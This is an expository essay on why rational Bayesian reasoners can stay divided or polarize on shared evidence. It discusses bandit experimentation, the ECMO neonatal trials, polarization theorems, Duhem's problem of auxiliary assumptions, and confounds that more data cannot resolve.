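Bo may refuse to bet because he dislikes risk or distrusts whoever will count the successes. If Ann is suspiciously keen, he may wonder whether she knows something he doesn't, although this worry should disappear once they have pooled their evidence. He may also be less sure than he said. Agranov and Detkova offered some participants who had reported a probability of 0% or 100% a choice between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $11 if they were right and nothing if they were wrong. The bet was worth taking only if they were at least 91% sure, and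 about three-quarters took it.

After a signal contradicted them, the same participants' median probability for the answer they had been certain of fell from 100% to 80%. A Bayesian who was literally 100% certain would not have moved at all, so people whose stated beliefs violate the argument's first premise may still be open to persuasion.

### Confident people see little to learn

Without a bet, the test is worth 10p to Ann and 89p to Bo by their own estimates, and 850 trials will probably cost more than that. Yet each can sincerely say that the other ought to pay for the test. Ann thinks Bo is about to miss a profit of £90, so she estimates that a test that reveals the truth is worth £89 to him. Bo thinks Ann is about to waste £10, so he estimates that it is worth £9.90 to her.

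Ann would have a reason to pay if Bo's opinion mattered to her, for example if he were a regulator who could approve the device. If it doesn't, she may not bother. (Parapsychologists refused a test that the chemist George Price proposed to convince sceptics, though the quarrel was also about fraud.)

Even someone who is unsure and chooses optimally may stop experimenting before finding the truth. The economist Michael Rothschild showed this in 1974 with a two-armed bandit, a model named after a slot machine, in which a player can learn how often each arm pays out only by pulling it. Rothschild's player was a shop choosing between two prices. The shop learns about a price from each sale or refusal at that price, but it expects to earn less today if it charges the price that seems worse. If the shop values future profits less than present ones, its best policy carries some chance that it will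 settle on the worse price for good.

Fishman and Gandal (1993), in *Experimentation and Learning with Network Effects*, give a simple version. A seller trades for two periods without knowing at first whether customers will all pay £10 or only £5. Charging £10 in the first period reveals which, but the seller sells nothing in that period if customers will pay only £5. Let *q* be the seller's probability that customers will pay £10. Trying £10 first brings in an average of 10*q* in the first period and 10*q* + 5(1 − *q*) in the second, while charging £5 in both periods brings in a guaranteed £10. So the test is worth running only if *q* is at least one third. A seller who starts at 30% will charge £5 in both periods and never find out whether customers would have paid £10.

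Competition can make sellers even less willing to run the test. In Fishman and Gandal's model with two sellers, a seller who charges too much at the start also loses the later customers, who buy from whichever firm has more users, so neither seller will try £10 unless *q* is at least one half. When *q* is between a third and a half, a monopolist would learn the truth but two competitors would not.

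A seller can also get stuck at a price that gives no information. In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) consider a seller with two theories of demand. Under one, the chance of a sale falls steeply as the price rises, and under the other it falls slowly. In their example, both theories predict a 50% chance of a sale at a price of 1, so every result at that price has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the seller's opinion doesn't change. A seller who always charges what seems best for the next customer can drift towards that price and stop learning. Harrison and colleagues show that two small modifications of this policy limit the total loss to a fixed amount, however many customers arrive.

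Rothschild's result depends heavily on impatience. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, notes that F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding optimal rule leads to complete learning if the player doesn't discount the future. But a doctor choosing a treatment has a strong reason to discount the future, because her current patient won't benefit from what she learns for the next one.

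### When conviction makes the test unethical

If Ann is a doctor who is 99% sure that a treatment saves lives, a randomised trial requires her to withhold it from half of her patients. The usual answer is the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman's 1987 argument that a trial is ethical if there is "an honest, professional disagreement among expert clinicians" about which treatment is better. He called this clinical equipoise, as *Artificial womb technology and clinical translation* explains. By this standard, Ann and Bo can both be sure, because their disagreement justifies the trial. But Ann still has to act against her own judgement for half of her patients, and once she has persuaded most of her profession, the trial is no longer justified.

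Doctors faced this problem with ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation), in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body while the lungs recover. Its early advocates used it on newborns with failing lungs who seemed very likely to die without it. The surgeon Robert Bartlett, who had reported the first newborn survivor in 1976, ran a trial at the University of Michigan that he and his colleagues published in 1985. To give as few babies as possible the treatment they expected to be worse, they chose each baby's treatment by drawing a ball from an urn, which started with one ball for each treatment. They added an ECMO ball whenever a baby survived on ECMO or died without it, and would have added a ball for conventional treatment if a baby had died on ECMO or survived without it.

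The first baby got ECMO and survived, the second got conventional treatment and died, and the other ten got ECMO and survived. The trial did not convince the critics, who had only one conventionally treated baby to compare with the rest. Anyone who doubted that such babies usually died under conventional care learned almost nothing about their death rate from one case.

A second trial, at Harvard, was designed to give each baby an equal chance of either treatment until four babies had died in one group, then give every later baby the other treatment. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died and none of the nine on ECMO did, so the doctors switched to ECMO, and 19 of the next 20 babies survived. The trial's statistician, Ware, concluded in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (1989) that ECMO increases survival. Some critics thought the Michigan results had already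 made it wrong to withhold ECMO, while others thought the numbers were still too small. The doctors had also asked for consent only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO, which added to the controversy.

British doctors were not convinced, so they ran a larger trial and published the results in 1996. Each of 185 babies had an equal chance of being transferred to one of five ECMO centres or continuing conventional care. Of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the other 92. The monitoring committee recommended stopping recruitment early.

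| Trial | Deaths, ECMO group | Deaths, conventional group | Likelihood ratio for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 | 31 |
| Harvard, 1989 | 1 of 29 | 4 of 10 | 47 |
| United Kingdom, 1996 | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 | about 730 |

For each trial, the last column compares the best-fitting pair of survival rates with the best-fitting single rate for both treatments. This favours ECMO, because anyone who had to name the two rates beforehand would get a smaller ratio against that single rate. The urn's probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so they cancel. Someone as sceptical as Bo, with odds of 1:100, would have reached about 24% after the Michigan trial alone, 32% after the Harvard trial alone and 88% after the British trial alone. The Harvard figure also assumes that the last 20 babies, who were not randomised, were as ill as the first 19.

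The British trial did persuade people. The protocol for *CESAR*, a later British trial of ECMO in adults, calls it highly successful and adapts its design. But about 24 more babies would have lived if the conventional group had died at the same rate as the ECMO group. The planners of CESAR did not think the newborn results settled the question for adults, and they justified randomising again by arguing that doctors treating adults were still in equipoise.

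## When the two sides read the same result differently

The third premise is that both sides agree on what each hypothesis predicts. When they do, every result multiplies Ann's and Bo's odds by the same factor, so their opinions move in the same direction, though not necessarily by the same amount. The one exception so far was the counter, whose reading would have moved them in opposite directions if Bo had been certain it had a fault.

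Nielsen and Stewart give the exact condition for this to happen. Take two people, neither of them certain about a claim A, and let the first person's probability for A be no higher than the second's. Evidence E *polarizes* them about A if it lowers the first probability and raises the second. It does so exactly when

P₁(E | A) / P₁(E | not A) < 1 < P₂(E | A) / P₂(E | not A)

The same result must have a likelihood ratio below 1 for the person who doubts A more, and above 1 for the other. This follows at once from the odds form of Bayes's rule. The condition covers any finite amount of evidence, since a whole series of results counts as one event. (The word has a different sense in Nielsen and Stewart's Consensus-or-Polarization Law.)

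### An election and a coin

In Nielsen and Stewart's first example, two polling experts consider an election with four candidates, two from each party. They then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries.

| | Candidate 1 (party X) | Candidate 2 (party X) | Candidate 3 (party Y) | Candidate 4 (party Y) | Party X wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, before | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 42% |
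| Second expert, before | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 58% |
| First expert, after | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 33% |
| Second expert, after | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 67% |

The first expert thinks party X has nominated its weaker candidate and party Y its stronger one. The second thinks candidate 1 is the strongest of the four. For the claim that party X will win, the news has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 for the first expert and about 1.4 for the second, so the gap between them doubles from 17 percentage points to 33. (The example treats the primary results as revealing only that the winner will be candidate 1 or candidate 3.)

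In the second example, two people start out agreeing about the claim being tested. A sealed box may contain a red ball. One person gives this a probability of 10% and the other 90%. Someone is about to toss a coin that both consider fair and unconnected with the box. The claim A is that the coin and the box "match", meaning heads and a red ball, or tails and no red ball. Before the toss, both people give A a probability of exactly 50%. If the coin lands heads, A is true only if the box contains a red ball, so the first person drops to 10% and the second rises to 90%. If it lands tails, the first rises to 90% and the second drops to 10%.

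They can therefore be certain beforehand that the toss will make their beliefs about A diverge. In the theorem of Kartik, Lee and Suen, by contrast, people who agree on the likelihoods expect evidence to bring their beliefs closer together. The toss turns an existing disagreement about the box, which had no effect on their beliefs about A, into a disagreement about A. Opening the box would end both disagreements.

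### The theorem that rules polarization out

Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2013), in *Polarization and Ambiguity*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict both examples. It concerns a single quantity with a finite list of possible values, such as the device's success rate. Two people, a believer and a sceptic, each give some probability to every value on the list. The believer's beliefs are higher, meaning that for every threshold, the believer gives at least as much probability to rates above it as the sceptic does. If both use Bayes's rule and agree how probable each result is at each rate, no result can move the believer's beliefs up and the sceptic's down.

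*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) sketches the proof before extending it. The proof starts with the lowest and highest rates. Bayes's rule raises a person's probability for a given rate exactly when that rate made the result more probable than the person had expected overall. Suppose that the believer moved up and the sceptic moved down. Then the sceptic's probability for the lowest rate cannot have fallen, and the believer's cannot have risen. So the probability of the result under the lowest rate was at least as high as the sceptic's overall probability for the result, and no higher than the believer's. At the highest rate the inequalities are reversed. Both can hold only if the two people gave the result the same overall probability and each extreme rate gave it that probability too, in which case neither person's probability for either extreme has changed. The same reasoning then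 applies to the next rates in from the ends, and so on, until it shows that none of either person's probabilities have changed.

The definition of "higher" matters here. Suppose the rate is 50%, 60% or 70%. The sceptic gives these rates probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the believer gives them 10%, 30% and 60%, and a test shows that the rate is not 60%. The sceptic's average estimate falls from 55% to about 53%, and the believer's rises from 65% to about 67%. But the sceptic's probability for a rate of 70% has risen from 10% to 14%, so by this definition the sceptic has not simply moved down. Baliga and colleagues point out that in some examples other economists had offered as Bayesian polarization, only the averages or medians moved apart.

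Baliga and colleagues' own explanation of polarization gives up Bayes's rule. It assumes that people dislike depending on probabilities they are unsure of and therefore hedge their predictions towards the middle. A new result changes how much they want to hedge, so to keep to the plan they thought best beforehand, they have to update their beliefs differently from Bayes's rule. Two such people with sufficiently extreme and opposite views can then move apart after a result that favours neither side. Baliga and colleagues apply this to a 1983 experiment in which people watched a film of a child answering some test questions correctly and others wrongly. Viewers led to believe she came from a richer home rated her ability higher after the film, and those led to believe she came from a poorer one rated it lower.

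### A second uncertain matter

The theorem and the examples are compatible because the examples include a second uncertainty. The two polling experts agree on how probable the news is given each *candidate's* victory. It is certain if candidate 1 or 3 wins and impossible if candidate 2 or 4 wins. Both experts therefore raise their probabilities for 1 and 3 and drop 2 and 4 to zero. They disagree about the party because "party X wins" leaves open which of its candidates wins. To find how probable the news is if party X wins, each expert has to average over the party's two candidates, using their own probabilities as weights. The first expert assigns 40% of party X's chances to candidate 1, and the second assigns her 86%.

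Likewise, the likelihood of any hypothesis that leaves something open is an average over the open possibilities, weighted by the reasoner's prior. So the third premise is partly about priors. Two people who agree on how devices and counters behave can still disagree about how probable a reading is under H1 if they disagree about which sort of counter they have.

In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) describe a large country deciding whether to help rebels against a dictator. Its citizens have formed different impressions of the dictator over the years, but they all follow the same news about the rebels. As they learn more about the rebels, one group becomes more convinced that the rebels would be better than the dictator, and the other that they would be worse.

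They tested an abstract version in the laboratory. Subjects judged whether two hidden things matched. Each subject got a private clue about the first, then everyone saw the same clues about the second. Those with opposite private clues moved apart as the public clues accumulated. When the public clues covered both things, the disagreement faded. In the last round, subjects also saw what the others in their group had chosen in every earlier round. That was enough to work out the others' private clues and agree, but a sizeable minority kept their opposing views. On average, subjects gave their own information more than twice the weight of other people's. They made this mistake only when they had to infer the information from other people's choices, not when they saw it directly. This is another reason to exchange evidence rather than conclusions.

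### Which structures allow it

Jern, Chang and Kemp proved that the same result cannot move two people's beliefs in opposite directions on a simple two-way question, and they also worked out in which other cases it can. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014), they drew each situation as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the ones that depend on it. Each network contained a hypothesis with two possible values, some data and one further variable. They assumed that the two people agree on the diagram and on every probability in it except those of variables that no arrow points to.

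The two people must agree about whether the data count for or against the hypothesis if every route from the starting variables to the data runs through the hypothesis, but they may disagree if some route bypasses it. In one of their examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. The spectator who believes that Smith has the white pieces concludes that Smith is the better player, while the one who believes that Jones has them concludes that Jones is. They can disagree because who plays white affects the board by a route that bypasses who plays better.

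The analysis also shows that a network allows two people's opinions to move apart on shared evidence if and only if it allows them to move towards each other from opposite directions. This undermines a common view that shared evidence can rationally bring opinions together but never drive them apart.

Psychologists had often treated polarization as a clear sign of bias. In the best-known study, from 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. One of the researchers later wrote, with another psychologist, that this was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable", but Jern and colleagues described two normative strategies that could produce it.

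In the first, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks there is a 20% chance that most experts agree. Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that it deters crime and an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. Both accept that if the experts are right about deterrence, a study finds the truth nine times in ten, while if they are wrong, their bias makes a study equally likely to come out either way. Two studies with opposite results are then more probable if the experts are wrong (25% for a given order, against 9%). Alice thinks that if the experts are wrong, it is most likely because they deny a deterrent effect that exists. For her, the pair of studies therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 in favour of deterrence, and she rises from 80% to 88%, while Bob falls from 20% to 12%.

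Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of the 1979 study cannot rule out that its participants reasoned like this. To see whether such cases depend on carefully chosen numbers, they also ran six simulations, filling in the networks at random 20,000 times in each. In networks where a route bypassed the hypothesis, the beliefs of two people with random priors moved apart in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials.

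In their experiment, they gave people background beliefs instead of guessing what people already believed. A patient has one of four diseases, two in class A and two in class B, and only the class matters for treatment. In their illustration, a doctor gives A1 a probability of 5%, A2 30%, B1 40% and B2 25%, so class B has a probability of 65%. A test names the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. One test names A1 and another names B1. They can't both be right, and A1 is rare, so the doctor mostly discounts the A1 result and raises the probability of class B to 82%. A second doctor, with the probabilities for the two classes reversed, sees the same results and lowers the probability of class B from 35% to 18%. If the tests had named A2 and B2 instead, the first doctor would have lowered the probability of class B to 50%.

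Jern and colleagues recruited 417 participants online and showed them a chart of how common each disease was. Participants gave their confidence in the more likely class, saw two conflicting test results and answered again. Some first had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate. Among these, 43% became more certain when the results were polarizing, compared with 22% of a control group whose tests named only the class. When the results should have made them less certain, 63% became less certain, compared with 39% of the control group. Participants who did not have to choose shifted in the same directions, but even with polarizing results their most common response, at 40%, was to become less certain. People's reactions therefore depended on their background beliefs as Bayes's rule predicts, although most of those who should have become more certain did not.

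### Polarization on every issue at once

In all these cases people polarize about one matter because they disagree about another, but Danenberg shows that they can polarize about both. Suppose two people are unsure whether the liberal or the conservative policy is best on the economy and on immigration. One gives "both liberal" a probability of 3/8, "both conservative" 1/8 and each mixed combination 1/4. The other swaps the first two probabilities. The first person then gives the liberal option a probability of 5/8 on each issue, and the second gives it 3/8.

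Now both learn that the liberal option is best on both issues or on neither, but not which. The first person moves to 75% for the liberal option on both issues, and the second to 25%. If they had learned instead that the liberal option is best on exactly one issue, both would have moved to 50% on each issue and agreed completely.

Danenberg proves that when there are two issues with two options each, only evidence that the issues are aligned can permanently polarize people on both. With more options, evidence can do so only if it meets three conditions. It must leave the extreme positions on each issue open while ruling out some combinations, it must not point to one side overall, and it must not pair high values on one issue with low values on the other. Danenberg compares the second condition to balanced news coverage, and suggests that people might polarize on learning that an ideology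 makes mixed positions inconsistent. This mechanism is possible, but the proof isn't evidence that it explains any actual divide.

Polarization over combinations of issues has limits. In the example, both people double their probability for "conservative on both", one from 1/8 to 1/4 and the other from 3/8 to 3/4. Danenberg proves that a single piece of evidence can make people polarize on every claim of the form "at least this conservative on each issue", but an endless series of independent signals of one kind cannot leave them polarized in that way. If polarization must hold for every set of combinations that contains, along with any combination, all the more conservative ones, even one piece of evidence cannot produce it. This extends the theorem of Baliga and colleagues to any number of issues. Danenberg also shows that any informative result moves both people the same way on at least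 two fully specified possibilities, the one under which the result was most probable and the one under which it was least probable.

### Endless evidence and a small doubt

The two people in Danenberg's example disagree forever because the evidence never distinguishes between the two remaining possibilities. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that lasting disagreement can arise under much weaker conditions.

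The standard account assumes that people know how often a signal appears under each hypothesis, so a long enough run reveals the frequency and therefore the hypothesis. Acemoglu and colleagues let each person be slightly unsure of those frequencies. After an endless run, both people know the actual frequency exactly, but each must still judge how probable each hypothesis had made it. In effect, the whole run is a single observation, with a likelihood ratio that may be modest and may differ from person to person.

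In the earlier example of Ann, Bo and the counter, Ann expects the recorded success rate to settle between 59.5% and 60.5% if H1 is true, and between 49.5% and 50.5% if H0 is true. Bo thinks the counter reads a little high, so he expects 61% to 62% under H1 and 51% to 52% under H0. Under either hypothesis, each of them allows a 1% chance that they have misjudged the counter, in which case the recorded rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

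The rate settles at exactly 60%. Ann expected this under H1, and under H0 it could have happened only if she had misjudged the counter, so her likelihood ratio for H1 is about 9,900. Bo expected it under neither hypothesis. He concludes that he misjudged the counter, and since he thinks that was equally likely under both hypotheses, his likelihood ratio is exactly 1. After infinitely many trials, he still gives H1 a probability of 1%, while Ann gives it more than 99.99%. Both expect the counter to keep showing 60%, as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires, but they still disagree about the device.

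Before the trials, each is about 99% sure of learning the truth and about 99% sure that the other will learn nothing about the device. Reducing the 1% doubt to one in a million does not help, because Bo's likelihood ratio is still 1. Agreeing more closely about the counter does not help either. If their ranges were a hundred times narrower and a hundred times closer together, the rate Ann expects would still fall outside Bo's range. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that for every standard model, there is a way to add an arbitrarily small amount of doubt that leaves both people almost certain they will disagree substantially and permanently.

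If Bo had no doubt at all, he would have agreed with Ann. He would have treated 60% as an unlucky run from a counter that should show 61%, which is much easier to believe than a lucky run from one that should show 52%, and he would have kept that explanation however long the run became. Acemoglu and colleagues find this stubbornness unappealing and contrast it with two more natural reactions. A university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work will be impressed by a candidate with five papers in it, but a candidate with 2,000 will make her doubt what she heard. Traces of nuclear material at three sites suggest a secret weapons programme, but traces in every building suggest a faulty instrument.

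Whether disagreement lasts depends on how quickly a person's probability falls off away from the rate they expect. Suppose Bo's doubts are centred on 61.5% and 51.5%. If his probability density falls with the inverse square of the distance from each centre, a rate of 60% gives him a likelihood ratio of about 32, however tightly he concentrates the rest of his probability, and he ends at 24%. If his doubts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a point, the ratio is more than 10 to the power 60, and he agrees with Ann. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, in their leading example, agreement breaks down when the tails fall slowly, as in the inverse-square case, and survives when they are thin, as in the normal case.

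They also show that when the doubts are small, the two people are close for a long middle period. Here is Bo in the original version, with 60% successes throughout.

| Number of trials | Bo's probability for H1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 67% |
| 30,000 | 3% |
| No limit | 1% |

A thousand trials cannot distinguish 60% from 61.5%, so Bo takes the result as good evidence for H1. Only much longer runs convince him that the rate is not one he expected under either hypothesis. The doubt about the counter hardly matters in an experiment of the size Ann and Bo need, and the theorem is relevant mainly in the limit of many trials. Larger samples don't protect against the problem, though, because they measure the wrong rate more precisely.

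### Scientists who share all their data

In Acemoglu's model nobody discusses the counter. Michelini, Osorio and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific Disagreements and the Diagnosticity of Evidence*, simulated scientists who do. In each run, 5 to 100 scientists start out 50% confident in a hypothesis H, which is true, and all see the results of every experiment. Each data point is a 1 or a 0, and because H is true, 1s appear half the time. The scientists agree on how often 1s would appear if H were false, but each has their own view of how often 1s would appear if H were true.

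Suppose H is true and predicts 50% 1s, and scientists agree that the figure would be 70% if H were false. Each time they see one 1 and one 0, those who correctly think H predicts 50% multiply their odds on H by about 1.2. The factor is about 0.4 for those who think H predicts 10%, because half 1s is closer to 70% than to 10%, and about 0.8 for those who think it predicts 80%. Only scientists whose figure for H is between 30% and 70% will tend towards the truth. More data will tend to make those outside that range more confident that H is false.

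After each experiment, the scientists talk only to colleagues whose belief in H and view of the evidence are both close enough to their own. Each then adopts the average of the group's views about what H predicts and reinterprets all the data so far. A run normally ends when everyone's belief in H is above 99% or below 1%.

Across all the settings that Michelini and colleagues tried, 78% of communities reached a correct consensus. Nearly all communities did so when the scientists' initial views of the evidence were fairly similar, and the spread of those views mattered more than any other single factor. But in one range of settings, where scientists listened to people whose views of the evidence were moderately different from their own but not very different, larger experiments made a correct consensus *less* likely. Most of the drop came from increasing the size of each experiment from 5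 data points to 25.

They explain this with an example of three scientists. Wilma is roughly right about what H predicts, while Luke's estimate is too low and Heidi's is too high. After a large experiment, Wilma is much more confident in H, and Luke and Heidi are much less so. Wilma's opinion of H is now too far from theirs for them to talk. Luke and Heidi agree about H, but their estimates of what it predicts are too far apart for them to talk to each other. Nobody's view of the evidence changes, so the next experiment pushes Wilma further from the other two. After a small experiment, all three still have similar opinions of H, so Wilma talks to both. Luke's estimate rises, Heidi's falls, and soon all three interpret the data correctly.

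The mechanism depends on the scientists refusing to talk to people who disagree with them, and it assumes that their initial views average out to about the right one. With small experiments, communities also took longer to decide and, in some settings, more often agreed on the wrong answer. Michelini and colleagues suggest that scientists who disagree about what the evidence means should hold conferences on that question, and they do not recommend smaller studies.

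## Confounds and auxiliary assumptions

Michelini's simulated scientists disagreed about a single number. Real scientists can also disagree about background claims, such as the one about the counter that divided Ann and Bo. Philosophers call these claims *auxiliary assumptions*, and a disagreement about any of them can make the third premise fail.

### What a failed prediction refutes

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem argued against crucial experiments using one that many physicists thought had settled an old dispute about whether light consists of particles or waves. Newton had held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. The rival wave theory implied that it travels more slowly in water. François Arago proposed measuring the two speeds, and Léon Foucault later managed to do it, finding that light was slower in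 water.

Arago thought that such a result would refute the projectile theory. Duhem disagreed, because the prediction also depended on what Newton and his followers assumed about the forces that water exerts on a projectile entering it. Foucault had shown that at least one of these claims was wrong, but not which one. Duhem thought that if physicists had cared enough about keeping the projectile theory, they would have found other assumptions that reconciled it with Foucault's measurement. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer what is wrong from the whole patient's symptoms, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel.

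Otto Wiener tested Franz Neumann's theory about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. He worked out that, if Neumann was right, certain beams would produce light and dark bands, and he found no bands. But Wiener had assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that anyone willing to assume it depends on potential energy instead could keep Neumann's theory.

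Duhem had a second objection to crucial experiments, which is that refuting one of two theories proves the other only if there is no third. James Clerk Maxwell later described light as an electrical disturbance, which neither side had considered. (Ann and Bo run the same risk if their device works 55% of the time.)

Duhem did not think physicists could or should defend a theory forever. Jean-Baptiste Biot spent years patching the projectile theory, and gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem says logic did not compel Biot to do so, but that he would have lacked "good sense" if he had held out longer. Good sense is vague, though, and Duhem admits both camps in a long quarrel will claim to have it.

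### Dividing the blame

Bayesians try to replace good sense with a calculation. Suppose Hana gives a hypothesis a probability of 90% and Ivo gives it 40%. Both think the apparatus has a 60% chance of being sound, whether or not the hypothesis is true. They then get a result that is impossible if the hypothesis is true and the apparatus is sound, and equally probable in every other case.

| Combination | Hana before | Hana after | Ivo before | Ivo after |
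|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true, apparatus sound | 54% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Hypothesis true, apparatus faulty | 36% | 78% | 16% | 21% |
| Hypothesis false, apparatus sound | 6% | 13% | 36% | 47% |
| Hypothesis false, apparatus faulty | 4% | 9% | 24% | 32% |

Hana and Ivo each delete the first row and scale up the others until they add to 100%. Hana's probability for the hypothesis falls from 90% to 78%, and her trust in the apparatus falls from 60% to 13%. Ivo's probability for the hypothesis falls from 40% to 21%, but his trust in the apparatus falls only to 47%.

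The hypothesis allows this result only if the apparatus is faulty, so the likelihood ratio is 0.4 for both of them. But they now disagree about how likely the apparatus is to be faulty, so its next reading will have a different likelihood ratio for each. A single surprising result can therefore break the third premise, even for people who satisfied it at the start.

The philosopher Jon Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, applied this kind of calculation to a real case. Astronomers had noticed that the moon's motion was gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace announced that Newton's theory of gravity explained this, and they counted it as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, so that the same observations now counted against the theory, and yet hardly anyone thought worse of it. Astronomers instead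 gave up an assumption they had barely noticed making, that nothing such as tidal friction was changing the earth's rotation enough to matter. (A slowing earth makes the moon appear to speed up, because the earth's rotation is the clock.)

Dorling argues that this was rational, although it looks dogmatic. He guesses that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory 90% and the assumption about the earth's rotation 60%, the same figures as Hana's. The difference from Hana's case is that nearly all the rival theories had just as much trouble with the moon. Dorling estimates that astronomers gave only about 2% of the rivals' total probability to theories that would produce such an effect without help from tides or the like. With these figures, the probability of Newton's theory falls only from 90% to 89.7%, while that of the assumption falls from 60% to 0.3%. By contrast, if Laplace's calculation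 had been correct, its precise agreement with the observations would have favoured the theory by a factor of about 20.

Dorling contrasts this with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Many rival theories led people to expect a rise, so Marxists could not treat the failed prediction as a problem for every theory.

Michael Strevens proposed a general formula in 2001 for the effect of refuting a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumption together. If the two are independent beforehand, it is

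new P(H) = P(H) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H)P(A))

where A is the auxiliary assumption. It gives Hana's 78% and Ivo's 21%. It also implies that whichever claim was more probable beforehand suffers less. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this works only under a much stronger simplification than it appears to. The formula gives the whole effect of the result only if the result is as probable when the hypothesis is false as when the hypothesis is true and the auxiliary false. Strevens replied that he had meant to isolate one part of the effect, the part due to the refutation itself.

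Dorling's example of the moon shows how much the simplification can matter. An astronomer could have been less sure of Newton's theory, at 60%, and surer that the earth's rotation was steady, at 90%.

| | Newton's theory | Steady rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 90% |
| After, if the rivals explain the result easily (Strevens's formula) | 13% | 78% |
| After, if only 2% of the rivals do (Dorling's figures) | 56% | 7% |

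The blame moves from the theory to the assumption, although the astronomer started with the same opinion of both. So two people can agree on the hypothesis and the apparatus but assign the blame differently, because only one of them knows of a rival theory that explains the result.

The Bayesian answer to Duhem is therefore a good account of how one person should divide the blame for a failed prediction. Two people will divide it the same way only if they started with the same probabilities for everything that went into the prediction. Dorling's figures are informed guesses about what astronomers would have bet.

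Blaming an auxiliary assumption can also lead to discoveries, as the psychologist Gershman (2019) points out with the example of Neptune. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet should be, and observers found it in 1846. He later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the oddity. Both proposals were reasonable, and they could be settled because people could look for the planet without first agreeing about Newton's theory.

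### A bias that more data cannot remove

Some disputes about auxiliary assumptions are easy to overlook because both sides accept the data. Suppose a study measures the sum of a treatment's effect and a bias, such as patients' tendency to report feeling better when a doctor takes an interest in them. The study can determine this sum to any precision, but it cannot separate the two parts. The bias is a *confound*, a cause other than the disputed one that could produce the same result.

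Jo and Kit both start with a best guess of zero for the effect and zero for the bias. They differ only in how large they think each might be. Jo's prior for the effect is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and for the bias 0.5. Kit's are the reverse. After unlimited data the sum is exactly 5, and the standard formula shares it out in proportion to the prior variances:

estimated effect = 5 × (variance of effect) / (variance of effect + variance of bias)

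Jo's posterior mean is 5 × 4/4.25, or about 4.7, and Kit's is 5 × 0.25/4.25, or about 0.3. Both have a posterior standard deviation of only about 0.49, so both are confident, yet their means are about nine standard deviations apart.

Smaller studies would have divided them less. If single measurements have a standard deviation of 10 and happen to average 5, the estimates are as follows.

| Measurements | Jo's estimate of the effect | Kit's estimate | Gap |
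|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| No limit | 4.7 | 0.3 | 4.4 |

Before the study they had the same best guess, and all of the gap between them comes from data that neither disputes. The data can't show which of them had the better prior, because their priors for the sum are identical, with a standard deviation of about 2.06. They therefore found the 5 equally surprising and will make identical forecasts of any further measurements, and Vovk's Sceptic could not win money from either by betting at the other's odds. Their disagreement matters, unlike the one between the people who knew a coin's bias and argued about whether it was a nickel or a dime, but the data can't settle it either.

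In the theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues, a small doubt about the measurements matters only in very long runs. Kit's doubt is large enough to matter after 25 measurements.

### What a better design can do

Jo and Kit need a second study that differs from the first in more than size. The most direct option is to vary the suspected cause by giving patients a sham treatment with the same attention from the same doctors. If the sham produces an average of 1, both will put the bias at 1 and the effect at 4, whatever their priors were. This works only if both accept that the bias is equally large with the sham and the real treatment, which is another auxiliary assumption, though usually a more modest one.

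They could instead repeat the study in many laboratories whose biases are independent and so mostly cancel out. If 100 such laboratories get an average of 5, Kit's estimate rises to 4.3. If all the laboratories share one bias, Kit's estimate stays at 0.3.

*Blinding* prevents a bias from arising by keeping people ignorant of something that might influence them. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who got the real treatment. If blinding persuades both Jo and Kit that any remaining bias has a standard deviation of just 0.25, a result of 5 gives Jo an estimate of 4.9 and Kit 4.0. It helps only against the routes that the blinding covers, and a stubborn sceptic can always suspect another. (When the sceptic Richard Wiseman and the parapsychologist Marilyn Schlitz ran the same staring experiment side by side, only Schlitz's sessions at first showed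 an effect.)

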